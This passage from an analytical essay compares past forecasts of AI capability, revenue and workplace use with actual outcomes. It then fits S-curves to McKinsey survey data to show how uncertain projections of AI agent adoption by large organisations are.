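| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Revenue | Superforecasters expected $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
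| Work tasks done with help from AI | Use | Most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Some of the errors were very large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

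Forecasts for shorter periods did better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also fairly close on tests of software engineering and simple computer use, although they underestimated progress on a hacking benchmark by 20 percentage points. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research during 2027, but its early predictions were mostly too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, by Todd's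 account, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Only one of the forecasts in the table, the one for revenue, concerns use. It was also too low, but that is weak evidence of when most firms will rely on agents. Revenue is closer to use than a test score is, since somebody has to pay. But it can grow without the product reaching many new people, because existing customers spend more, particularly programmers who run agents all day. Todd and most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

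Todd expects AI to help with 12% of work tasks by 2027 and thinks the forecast could still be on track. The survey by Bick and colleagues offers a rough check, although it counts hours instead of tasks. If the share of US work hours involving generative AI keeps growing as it did between late 2024 and mid-2026, it will be 8% to 9% at the end of 2027, so reaching 12% would require faster growth.

Two older predictions show how much forecasts of AI's capabilities and forecasts of its use can differ in accuracy. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, described what AI might look like in 2026. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but report that his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists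 because AI would read scans better within five years. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk show that demand for radiologists is projected to grow for decades. The reason is apparently not that anyone has identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI.

A prediction can also come true for one company long before it does for an industry. In March 2025, Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed. By September 2026, 18 months after the prediction, it was true at Anthropic, Amodei's own company. Todd suggests that what company leaders expect in six months tends to happen in six to 18 months. Amodei's prediction just fits that range, but only at Anthropic.

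### Projecting one survey forward

The share of large organisations scaling agents in McKinsey's survey rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026. It is tempting to extend that rise along an S-curve. If every large organisation will eventually scale agents, the yearly growth rate is

k = ln(0.40 / 0.60) - ln(0.27 / 0.73) = 0.59.

The time from 40% to 80% is then

(ln(0.80 / 0.20) - ln(0.40 / 0.60)) / 0.59 = 3.0 years,

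which gives mid-2029. With a lower ceiling, the same two surveys give a different answer.

| Ceiling | k per year | Share in mid-2027 | Date of 50% | Date of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.59 | 55% | Early 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 85% | 0.65 | 53% | Early 2027 | Late 2030 |
| 60% | 0.89 | 50% | Mid-2027 | Never |

As with the expense agent, every curve in the table fits both survey results exactly, because two results aren't enough to determine a curve's ceiling, growth rate and midpoint.

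Sampling error adds to the problem. If the 2025 survey had about as many respondents from large organisations as the 2026 one, and both samples were random, the 95% interval for k with a 100% ceiling would run from about 0.35 to 0.83. Large organisations would then take two to five years to go from 40% to 80%.

The full-ceiling curve also gives odd results when extended backwards. It implies that 10% of large organisations were scaling agents in mid-2023 and 6% in mid-2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Growth must have been faster at some point before 2025, so k has not been constant. k could fall further once the organisations that find agents easiest to use have adopted them, or rise if better models open up new uses.

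At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. With zero growth, the formula gives no date for reaching any higher level. Adoption could still rise, since small firms may be waiting for products that need less setup, and a single flat year could also be chance. But a forecast that combined the two groups would apply one curve to organisations that are behaving quite differently.

Even a date of 2029 would apply only to organisations that are scaling agents in at least one business function. Agents might not yet do most of the work in that function, and people might still be checking it. Another year of data may not settle even that date, because the three curves predict 55%, 53% and 50% for mid-2027, and a survey of this size has a margin of error of about four points.
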